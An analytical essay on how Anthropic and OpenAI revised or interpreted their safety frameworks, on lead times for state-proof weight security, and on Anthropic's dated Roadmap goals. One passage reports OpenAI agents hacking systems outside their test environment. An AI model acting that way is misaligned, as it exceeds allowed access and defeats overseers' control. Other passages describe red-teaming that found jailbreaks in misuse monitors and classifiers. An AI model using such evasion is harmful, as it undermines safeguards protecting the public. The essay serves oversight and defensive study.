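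The two sides partly meant different things by defining a safety level, which can mean saying which abilities trigger it, which tests give warning of those abilities, or which protections it requires. By May 2025, Anthropic had described the abilities. It wrote that a model that substantially helped a moderately resourced state weapons programme would probably need ASL-4 protections, which it would explain in a future update. The other threshold the employee named, full automation of an entry-level researcher's job, required only ASL-3 security and a written argument that the company had the risks of a misaligned model under control. Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define the warning tests, but Lovely found that the current policy did not include them.

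Anthropic had recorded the change 52 days before the release. In the changelog of version 2.1, it wrote that it was dropping its commitment to define tests for the next level in advance. It argued that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, so the commitment would add "unnecessary complexity". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. The summary on its update page mentions this new promise but not the one it replaced, so someone who read only the summary would have thought that Anthropic had added a commitment.

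Anthropic had a fair reason for dropping the old promise, since its thresholds for weapons and for AI research do require different combinations of protections. But the promise also created lead time, and keeping it might have remedied the lack of urgency that Karnofsky saw in preparations for ASL-4.

### Changing the rules after missing them

Anthropic had already loosened rules that it had failed to follow. When it rewrote the policy in October 2024, it reported four shortfalls from the first year and explained the new rules in the same document.

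| Shortfall | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit | Extended the interval to six months |
| Staff replaced the autonomy tests listed in the policy without updating the policy | Stopped listing specific tests in the policy |
| Some tests left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers | Began tracking such gaps, and replaced a fixed amount of effort with a duty to match what attackers would try |
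| Tests in one area did not establish the sixfold safety buffer | Dropped the buffer and asked staff for informal forecasts |

Under the new rules, the late tests, the replaced tests and the missing buffer would not have counted as shortfalls. The change is suspicious only if the old rules were good. Anthropic said the three-month interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods, and that the three extra days had produced better results. Both claims are plausible, and the company disclosed the shortfalls voluntarily.

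*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique posted when the new version came out, argues that assessments could end up more than six months apart under the new policy. It says the old policy required testing every three months, while under the new one Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed and then start a full assessment. If staff checked every two months, one check might fall at five and a half months and the next at seven and a half. The assessment could take about another month, so results might arrive eight and a half months after the previous round. The critic accepted six months for the models of 2024 but thought it would be too long once models became more dangerous or progress sped up. An Anthropic employee replied that the company did intend to assess its models at least every six months.

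The same exchange shows how hard it can be for an outsider to identify a breach. The critic had accused Anthropic of misdescribing its autonomy rule. The 2023 policy set the threshold at success on more than half of a set of tasks and gave five examples. Anthropic later treated those five as an early warning, not as the threshold. The critic withdrew the accusation after another reader worked through the documents, because the five tasks were only examples of the kind Anthropic meant.

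That reader still thought they gave poor early warning. A model that could do 60% of such tasks would be over the threshold, but it would have about a 32% chance of passing two or fewer out of five. Anthropic gave each model ten attempts at a task and counted one success as a pass, so the test was stricter than this calculation suggests. Still, careful readers could misunderstand the rule Anthropic had written, and both the critic and the company lost time as a result.

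Anthropic also loosened its exception for emergencies in October 2024. The original policy allowed a substantial relaxation, after consultation with government authorities, if, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Under the new exception, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. No shortfall prompted this change, but it arguably mattered more than the other four because it made a competitor's behaviour a reason for Anthropic to lower its own safeguards.

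### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

A company can also keep the wording of its policy but announce that it means something narrower than readers thought. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says it will not release a model rated High until safeguards are in place.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, reports that the company treated its new coding model as High for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the warning mark on all three of the company's main tests. It applied the High designation as a precaution, much as Anthropic had taken a precautionary approach with Opus 4.

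OpenAI put safeguards against misuse in place, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for some users, but they were not finished. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks in the monitor and found six complete ones. OpenAI decided not to delay the launch because of them and said it would fix them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, built another in about ten hours.

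Five days after the release, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The group said that a High rating for cybersecurity also required safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model itself might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, and that OpenAI did not seem to have them. If so, the company might have broken SB 53, the California law that since January 2026 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

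OpenAI reports in its own document that it was monitoring the model's internal use, but only after the fact. It acknowledges that this would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report, the formal finding that protections against such risks are sufficient. The remaining dispute is therefore over whether the framework required that finding.

OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven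 Adler reached the same view. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, so her article is part of the complaint, not an independent check on it.

Whatever OpenAI originally meant, it applied two different burdens of proof. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not show otherwise, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy while admitting that it had no robust test for that ability and relied on substitutes. The company's own document also reports that US government testers found the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The testers were experts steering the model, so this does not prove that it could work alone for that long, but it is hard to reconcile with a confident finding that the model lacked the ability.

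OpenAI told Nolan that the model had completed the company's full testing process and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had backed the judgement on autonomy. The company also said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

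A similar argument arose in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked systems outside their test environment. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Calvin saying that an internal model appeared to meet the definition of Critical for cybersecurity, a level at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before development can continue. Again, OpenAI both wrote the definition and decided whether the model met it.

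### Telling a correction from a lower bar

Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without assuming that a loosened commitment is a broken one. He wrote that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but that making every change hard would keep bad rules in force. He expected the first version of Anthropic's policy to need major changes. Critics who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that belief.

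Outsiders can't easily judge a revision on its merits alone, because the company holds most of the evidence about what its safeguards can do. But they can look at how the company made the change.

| | Testing rules, October 2024 | ASL-4 promise, March 2025 | Insider footnote, May 2025 | OpenAI's reading, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the shortfalls | 52 days before the first ASL-3 release | 8 days before that release | On the day of the release |
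| Notice | Changelog and a public list of shortfalls | Changelog, but not the summary | Changelog and summary, as a minor change | A note in the system card |
| Published reasons | Specific, based on a year's experience | Specific | Specific, but disputed | The wording did not match the intention |
| Approval | Board, after consulting the Trust | Board, after consulting the Trust | Board, after consulting the Trust | Not stated for the reading itself |
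| Protection restored later | No sign of it | No | No sign of it | Due to be written into the framework as OpenAI reads it |

Timing is the most useful of these. A company that loosens a rule long before it needs to comply knows less about whether it will pass, so it is less likely to be fitting the rule to the result. Karnofsky warned that a change at the "last possible moment" would send a bad signal, although he was defending the 2026 rewrite, in which Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold models back. The insider footnote does badly on timing, and OpenAI's reading does worse because it appeared only with the product it excused.

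Publishing the reasons for a change helps only if they would have been just as good a year earlier. Everything Anthropic said about insiders and the weapons threshold was already true in October 2024, when it wrote the standard. The approaching deadline may have made the company think harder, as deadlines are meant to, or the company may have looked for a reason because it needed one. By contrast, its reasons for changing the testing rules came from a year of trying to follow them.

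Board approval is a weaker check than it sounds, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who propose changes to the policy, also judge whether the safeguards meet it. Lovely also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, and that six months later Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

Loosening a rule may make sense briefly, for example while engineers finish a control. A company that means the change to be temporary can set a date for restoring the old standard. With the insider footnote, Anthropic said only that it would keep improving these protections as it prepared for higher levels. No entry on its update page through May 2026 mentions bringing the excluded employees back into scope.

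These details affect how much work a framework can force, even if the company never breaks it. In the earlier example, staff who saw a 50% chance of a real delay expected a penalty of 55 units if a model reached the threshold before their safeguard was ready. Suppose they now see a 60% chance that leaders would narrow the requirement instead, with a penalty of 2 units in embarrassment. Their expected penalty falls to 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 2, or about 23. If a late change were prominent enough to carry a penalty of 20 units, their expected penalty would be 34. A company that makes late changes conspicuous can therefore keep the freedom to correct its rules while losing less of their force.

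Karnofsky spent a year pushing for the 2026 rewrite, which is good evidence of resistance to a large change that everyone would notice. Resistance seems to have been much weaker to a small change that mattered to an imminent launch, since the insider footnote took effect within 44 days of the previous version.

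## How many years ahead does high-assurance security have to start?

Anthropic did not design its ASL-3 controls to stop governments that single the company out. Stopping them requires different protections, some of which take years to build. A company that waits for a test to show that a model needs these protections will start far too late. Anthropic tried to prepare early for its next safety level, but by Karnofsky's account that went badly too.

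### What changes when the attacker is a state

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, about how to protect model weights. It divided attackers into five groups by resources and skill and described, for each group, a security level that would probably stop it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds | Independent layers of security |
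|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks sprayed at everyone | Commercial security products and good habits | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | The same basics everywhere, with no gaps | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and hostile employees | Few people with access to weights, and only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
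| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Critical protections in hardware, including limits on outgoing data | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those serving customers | 8 |

SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are different standards despite the similar names. SL3 covers employees who work with the weights, whom ASL-3 leaves out.

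RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and asked experts how feasible each was for different groups of attackers. Eight of these methods are probably feasible for states but not for criminals. A state can stockpile software flaws that nobody else has found, and its techniques may be years ahead of public research. It can also reuse its tools, so the cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to the cost of trying it on one more company.

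A company can do a lot to stop criminals by closing off ways in and giving fewer people access. At SL4, RAND's experts no longer trusted software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and wanted specialised hardware there. They also expected SL4 to slow and inconvenience researchers much more than lower levels would.

This distrust is why the number of layers is growing. If a company wants an attacker to have at most a 1% chance of getting through, two independent layers can each fail only 10% of the time, but eight can each fail 56% of the time. With eight, the company can therefore tolerate layers that a state would usually beat. The calculation no longer holds if one stolen administrator account or one flawed chip lets an attacker through several layers at once.

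The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that starts early on SL5 therefore risks spending years on protections that prove unnecessary or inadequate.

RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to put all the measures in place. It also thought nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers. This is a particular problem for companies that sell access to their models online.

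In the talk *Security*, a speaker from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project working towards SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. The estimate is an informed guess, because companies don't publish this information.

### Which protections take longest

According to RAND, a company that prioritized weight security could carry out most of the urgent measures within about a year, such as keeping the weights in fewer places and giving fewer people access to them. The measures needed against the most capable attackers might take five years. RAND advised starting soon on physical limits on outgoing data, on hardware that lets people use a model without reading its weights, and on isolated networks for training and research.

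The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), gives more detail on the slowest measures and covers only those that a company has to plan years in advance. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, which brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

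The whole research network would be isolated from the outside world, and the model weights would be kept in an even more restricted area within it. Researchers could not write and run code interactively in that area, because all code would first need to be tested and digitally signed. Each area would have to fit in one building, and any transfer too large for its limited connection would have to travel on encrypted disks. This could rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies might carry training updates between sites on disks once a day, but they call the idea speculative.

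**Secure chips.** The chips that run AI models would have to keep the weights safe even if an attacker controlled the rest of the computer. Chip makers have to build in the necessary features before the design goes to the factory, so a developer must make its requests while the chip is still being designed. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and that commercial chip makers did not plan for physical attacks. A developer could avoid waiting for new chips by running only a small set of programs that it had checked both individually and in combination, but this would make its engineering harder.

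For buildings, the standard borrows from the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through double doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Because equipment can leak information through radio signals, the racks that process model weights need shielding that cuts the power of those signals by a factor of ten billion. Builders have to plan much of this before construction.

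Only people with the highest of five clearance levels could enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. A company can ask for detailed disclosures and interview references, but it cannot search government records as an intelligence agency can. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can be good enough. If it can't, the lead time includes the time needed to obtain government contracts or new laws.

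No one can estimate the lead time for protecting models from malicious outside data, which can contain hidden instructions or examples designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available detection does not stop sophisticated attackers. They require companies to hold incoming data in a separate area and invest in research, but acknowledge that the necessary breakthroughs may not come.

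A 2025 essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), written by people who had worked on the RAND report, reached similar conclusions. It said the United States would still be years from protecting AI systems against hostile states if it suddenly needed to. It also said that no existing facility could both make full use of the best models and defend them against such attackers. The essay proposed a government effort over two to three years, starting with small sites that would run finished models but not train new ones. Full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

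### The lead-time rule

A simple rule shows when a company has to start:

*months late = lead time − warning*

The lead time and the warning are both measured from the start of work. The lead time ends when the protection operates, and the warning ends when the company needs it. If the lead time is shorter, the company has time to spare.

Anthropic took 20 months to get from its first policy to ASL-3 protections. If it had started only when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three months before it needed those protections, and the work had still taken 20 months, they would have been 17 months late.

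RAND's rough estimate of the lead time for protection against the most capable states is 60 months. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He understood those thresholds to require security against state-backed attackers.

| Protection and start of work | Lead time | Warning | Late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3, from the first policy in September 2023 | 20 months | 20 months | 0 |
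| ASL-3, from the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 | 20 months | 3 months | 17 months |
| Protection from top states, from June 2024, about when RAND reported | 60 months | 44 months | 16 months |
| Protection from top states, from February 2026 | 60 months | 24 months | 36 months |

These figures are rough. Anthropic took twenty months but might have gone faster under more pressure, and RAND's five years was an example, not a measured duration. The thresholds that Karnofsky discussed may also require less than SL5. The Task Force's schedule is shorter, but a developer that became able to reach SL5 at the end of 2028 and needed six months to activate it would still be about 16 months late for a model that arrived in February 2028.

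The warning time could also be much shorter than two years. Anthropic told regulators in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold. That claim is disputed, but if it is right, a company that began five years of security work in February 2026 would finish about 51 months late.

Testing models cannot give enough warning for protections that take years to build. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a test that triggers at one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, as Anthropic's original safety buffer required, gives about ten months' warning. Five years' warning would require a test that triggers at about 1/59,000 of that level, and a model that weak would probably show nothing worth measuring. The decision to start therefore has to rest on a forecast, which sceptics can dispute more easily than a test result.

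If a policy forbids a company to go ahead without the protection, the company must pause for as many months as the protection is late. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in two years except by pausing development, "potentially for years", or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar. The 36 months in the table roughly match his judgement.

### The case for committing early

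The best argument for committing early is that a company can't make up for some delays by spending more later. It can spend more to hire engineers faster, but it can't add a security feature to a chip already in production. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't influence chip makers' plans retroactively.

A company also has weak commercial reasons to do the work on its own. IFP notes that it would bear only part of the harm from a theft or from a hidden flaw that a foreign government planted for use in wartime. Heavy spending on security puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals do not follow. A public commitment can bring consequences for a company that neglects the work, but it does little to make rivals do the same work.

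Developers can prepare early without working under extreme restrictions now. IFP wants companies and the government to develop the tools and decide later whether to use them, which it argues would not in itself slow AI progress. A developer could agree on requirements with chip makers and choose sites for secure buildings while its researchers carried on as before. The slow work can also run alongside more basic improvements. RAND normally recommends getting one security level working well before investing in the next, but it makes an exception for companies that must move up several levels within a few years.

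Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are a modest example of a safety framework prompting early security work. RAND had listed physical limits of this kind among the long-term measures to start soon, and it recommends enforcing them in hardware at SL4. Anthropic had a preliminary version running by May 2025. Stronger attackers were not yet in scope, but the ASL-3 commitment led Anthropic to start on a protection that would also matter against them.

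### What happened with ASL-4

Preparing for ASL-4 produced much less. Karnofsky says people generally took it to mean protecting the weights from state-backed programmes, and perhaps also making misuse safeguards strong enough to withstand those programmes. These goals were daunting, and the urgency of ASL-3 was gone. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that, because of regulation or slower progress, they wouldn't have to meet the standard soon.

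He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that the protections were on track. The alternative was a slowdown or halt, which he expected to bring little public benefit. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

When a target is out of reach, a company can have less reason to work toward it and more reason to deny that the work is needed. Suppose a company loses 100 units if it is late. In the earlier example, a three-month delay raised a team's chance of being late from 30% to 45%, so starting now was worth 15 units. If the team will almost certainly be late anyway, the delay might raise the chance from 95% to 97%, so starting now is worth only 2 units. A finding that the model is below the threshold would save the company the entire expected loss of 95 units.

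Karnofsky had once favoured these requirements, but he later wanted Anthropic to drop them. In 2023 he thought it was good to agree that state-proof security was desirable, start working towards it and "figure something out" if powerful models arrived before it was ready. He expected companies to reject targets they could not reach, and did not expect people to treat the policies as hard commitments that were difficult to revise.

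The ASL-4 experience is weaker evidence against early commitments than it first appears, because Anthropic committed to a distant outcome, stopping state hackers before the threshold, without setting steps along the way. Intermediate targets, such as agreeing chip requirements with suppliers by September, give engineers something to finish soon and let a team tell whether it is late. Nobody knows whether ASL-4 preparation would have gone better with such targets, because Anthropic published none.

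### Can an unmet target still be useful?

Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry that it does not expect to meet alone, so that others know how large the gap is. It wrote that its Risk Reports would address the gaps between those recommendations and its own security, and that it hoped publicising those gaps would help to change policy.

This could show governments where companies need help. A company can't easily arrange security-cleared staff or government-grade secure buildings alone, and a minister who reads only that a developer met all its commitments would have no reason to offer either. It also lets the developer's own staff see that meeting the current standard does not protect the weights from every attacker.

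The US government has begun to work on the problem. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, had found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres and urged governments to develop one. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, describes a voluntary draft publication on the subject from NIST, the American standards agency. Wiley notes that NIST's security publications have often become part of what regulators expect. NIST was carrying out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so the draft is not evidence that company frameworks persuaded the government to act.

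Karnofsky acknowledges that publishing an unmet target could backfire. Regulators might conclude that they can't leave security to companies, or they might dismiss the recommendations because they think the firms don't plan to follow them. He thinks there is some truth in both responses. Publishing a target also doesn't by itself shorten the lead time, because somebody still has to order the chips and design the buildings.

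### Anthropic's isolated-environment prototype

Anthropic began some of the long-lead work in 2026 under its new system of public goals. In February it promised to choose one to three ambitious security projects by 1 April. One of the seven candidates was a "mock secure research environment", a very small simulation of how its main work and computer systems might run under extreme security. It would have isolated networks, "green lines" for limited remote connections, and matching physical security. Anthropic wanted to learn how much productivity its researchers would lose.

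Anthropic chose this project and another, which checks that a model's answers come from the weights it is supposed to be running. It gave staff until 15 May to complete the first phase of the isolated environment, in which they were to list the necessary components and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. They would decide what to do next within two weeks, and Anthropic said it might lower the project's priority depending on what they found.

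On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline from 15 May to 30 September to speed up its ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were "a feasible path forward inside the next 1-2 years", the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It still planned to finish the first phase, hoping to reach a better-grounded view.

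The delay was reasonable, but it shows that preparing early competes with other work even before anyone has to work under the restrictions. The slow project needed some of the same resources as urgent work that would produce results sooner, and the urgent work took priority.

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. Staff had prototyped the company's main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security. They had explored the system changes that would take longest to make before the company could work without outside connections. They had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. Anthropic planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

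Staff had spent most of their effort on test environments for measuring lost productivity and had not focused on the matching physical security, "in favor of other work". This omission was significant because secure buildings are among the slowest protections to obtain, and an isolated network is really isolated only if the building that houses it is secure. MATS, a research training programme, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI developers and aims to have worked out how to build the real ones by 2028.

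Anthropic's October update does not give the loss of productivity that the prototype was meant to measure. It also does not mention the analysis of costs and timelines promised for the first phase, which would have replaced RAND's rough estimate of five years with one from a company that had tried some of the work. Anthropic did not say whether it still doubted that isolated networks were feasible within two years. Its plan to run models in isolation does not answer that question, because running a finished model is a narrower task than training and studying new ones.

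Anthropic marked the goal as complete and removed it from the Roadmap. None of the dated goals that remained on 19 October covers isolated networks. On the same page, Anthropic says it is plausible that by early 2027 its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Thiergart and colleagues cite a company approaching that point as a primary example of one that needs SL5.

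## Can public goals with dates replace a rule to hold back a model?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that implied commitment and introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. By October, Anthropic had reported the outcomes of five of the eight original goals. In November it held a model back, although no rule required it to.

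### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) centres on a table that lists, for each capability threshold, the protections Anthropic thinks every leading developer should have and those it plans to have itself, whatever its rivals do. The two sets nearly match at the basic weapons threshold, where Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects them to satisfy its recommendation.

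At the AI research threshold, Anthropic recommends much stronger measures than it plans to take itself. It recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, the level aimed at leading state hackers, and controls strict enough to bind even a company's chief executive. Its own plan is to complete some ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development, assess its models' behaviour, get better at finding jailbreaks and publish the results, but it does not commit to reaching SL4.

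Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably powerful model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can already make that case, it will wait until it can match them. Neither promise applies when a close rival has weaker protections. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is the most likely case and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead with its model.

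According to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, two researchers at GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could loosen if competitors did not match them. Since the rewrite, they say, it starts from looser requirements, which it will tighten if competitors also tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the plans that do not depend on anyone else.

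Anthropic said it made the change partly because its tests were ambiguous and the highest requirements were difficult to meet alone. American politics had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also repeated its worry that careless developers would set the pace, but conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

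Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He saw the rewrite mainly as a way to fix design flaws, such as the pressure that the threat of a pause put on risk assessments. He doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. The lack of regulation was also not new to him.

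### Can a smaller threat push harder?

Karnofsky argues for the Roadmap by comparing it to running, where he says trying to beat a personal record motivates people more than trying to beat a world record. When staff drew up the Roadmap, they asked who would have to work on each goal, whether those people thought it was feasible, and under what circumstances the company might regret the promise. People at Anthropic argued a lot about whether such goals would have as much force without the threat of a delay, and Karnofsky calls this "very much an open question".

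The penalties from the earlier examples show where he is probably right. Suppose the penalty for missing a reachable goal is 5 units of embarrassment, and putting off the work raises the chance of missing it from 20% to 60%. Starting now is then worth 0.4 × 5, or 2 units. Now suppose an unreachable goal is backed by a threat to stop, which staff think has a one-in-fifty chance of being carried out. If stopping carries a penalty of 100 units, the expected penalty for missing this goal is 5 + 100/50, or 7 units. Putting off the work raises the chance of missing it only from 95% to 97%, so starting now is worth 0.02 × 7, or 0.14 units. The reachable goal therefore gives staff about fourteen times as strong an incentive to start now, even though nobody will stop anything if they miss it.

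But Karnofsky's comparison both makes the goal reachable and removes the threat to hold back a model. If staff thought there was an even chance that the company would hold back a model over the *reachable* goal, the loss from missing it would be 55 units and starting now would be worth 22. His comparison is a good argument for choosing reachable goals, but it doesn't support removing the threat behind them.

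He has separate reasons for removing the rule. He saw misdirected effort and pressure on risk assessments under the old policy, and he argues that keeping its requirements alongside the Roadmap would have given staff two incompatible plans, "a recipe for dysfunction". The pressure on risk assessments is the strongest reason, since Anthropic judges its own results, but it would be weaker if somebody else judged them.

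The running comparison also leaves out that a runner can't always choose the target, as when they have to catch a train. Anthropic based its old requirements, however badly, on what it would take to stop a given attacker, and choosing a sensible goal for itself won't slow state hackers down. Its industry recommendations still estimate the security needed, but nobody at the company has a deadline for reaching it.

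### The Roadmap's record

Anthropic last updated the Roadmap on 19 October 2026. It keeps an archive of old goals with their original wording, so readers can check what it first promised. The table covers the eight goals of February 2026, the two projects that grew out of one of them in April, and two goals Anthropic added in October.

| Goal | Original date | Position on 19 October 2026 | Who judged it, and what is public |
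|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done, two chosen | Anthropic; the choices are public |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March; no follow-up goal set | Anthropic; the report is internal |
| Isolated research environment, first phase (set in April) | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" without physical security | Anthropic; a short summary |
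| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Done | Anthropic; the proposals are public |
| Prototype to verify which weights produced an answer (set in April) | 30 September 2026 | Done | Anthropic; a short summary |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, partly unmet | Anthropic; it reported the shortfall |
| Internal jailbreak testing that beats the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October | Anthropic; headline results, with more promised |
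| Fully automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due | Nobody yet |
| Central records of all critical AI development ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due | Nobody yet |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; two areas added | Nobody yet |
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators inside companies (set in October) | 15 December 2026 | Not yet due | Nobody yet |
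| Policy options on the pace of AI development (set in October) | 15 January 2027 | Not yet due | Nobody yet |

This record looks good. Anthropic completed four of the five February goals that had concluded, one of them early, and it disclosed its failures as well as its successes. How strong this evidence is depends on how hard the goals were and whether Anthropic would have reached them without the list.

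### The jailbreak-finding goal

The most impressive result came from red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. In February, Anthropic aimed to build a method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it could and warned that research progress is hard to predict, but it finished 87 days before the deadline.

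The test used eight questions from the bounties that Anthropic ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic used its automated system to try to get answers to those questions past three generations of classifier. The system did better than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

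Luck is very unlikely to explain this. If the system and the best human were evenly matched, the system would win all 23 decided comparisons about once in 8.4 million attempts. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, which they aren't, because a trick that works on one question often works on the next, but the gap is still very large.

It is less clear how far the result extends. Hundreds of people may find many different kinds of jailbreak, and comparing the best answer to each question doesn't measure that variety. Anthropic judged its own findings "more substantial in aggregate", the test it had set, and had not yet published a full account. The bounty crowd was also a fairly low bar for Anthropic's stated purpose of keeping ahead of large state-sponsored teams. Experts outside the bounty had already beaten a classifier system that held up well against the crowd.

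The result also means that the classifiers were easier to get past than the bounties had suggested. Finding these weaknesses helps only if staff then fix them, and the October update gives no figure for fixes.

The Roadmap's public date may have helped bring this work about, but Anthropic had other reasons to do it, since bounties are slow and each new classifier needs another round of testing. The models that drive such a system also improved a great deal during 2026, so the goal probably got easier as the date approached.

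More importantly, the Roadmap's best result came from the kind of work that least needed a forcing function. It was mostly a research problem, which a good team could solve without much help from the rest of the company. Anthropic justifies the Roadmap by the need to coordinate people "across reporting lines", the benefit that Karnofsky saw in the old policy. The goals that most need this coordination are the broad security improvements and the central records, and neither was due by October.

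### Goals that are hard to miss

Several of the other goals called for a document or a decision. To meet the first security goal, Anthropic had to pick at least one project and start it. For data retention, it had to write an internal report and then either set a new goal or announce that it would not. It announced that it would not. Similarly, one of the October goals is for Anthropic to publish, by 15 January 2027, either policy options for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to.

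A company can hardly miss a goal like that unless it forgets about it. These goals can still be useful, because having to explain a decision in public can change the decision. But they show little about whether a public date can make a large company do something difficult.

Anthropic's policy goal in February was broader than the document that met it. The company had described a "regulatory ladder" of rules that would grow stricter as models grew more dangerous and might eventually resemble the regulation of nuclear energy. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, set out what governments should do "in the near term", such as requiring developers to test their most capable models and bring in external evaluators. In October, Anthropic wrote that this framework concentrated on blocking or deterring the release of dangerous systems, and that governments might also need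 to act on the speed of development. A company with a policy staff and a strong interest in how governments regulate it would surely have published something similar even without the goal.

The project to verify answers was more substantial. Anthropic worries that a sophisticated attacker might alter a model after training to sabotage the company's work or use the model for other purposes. If staff could check that each answer came from a particular set of weights, they would notice the change. Engineers built a prototype that runs this check on the systems that serve customers. During the project, they also began cryptographically signing all the text that moves between Anthropic's internal systems, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

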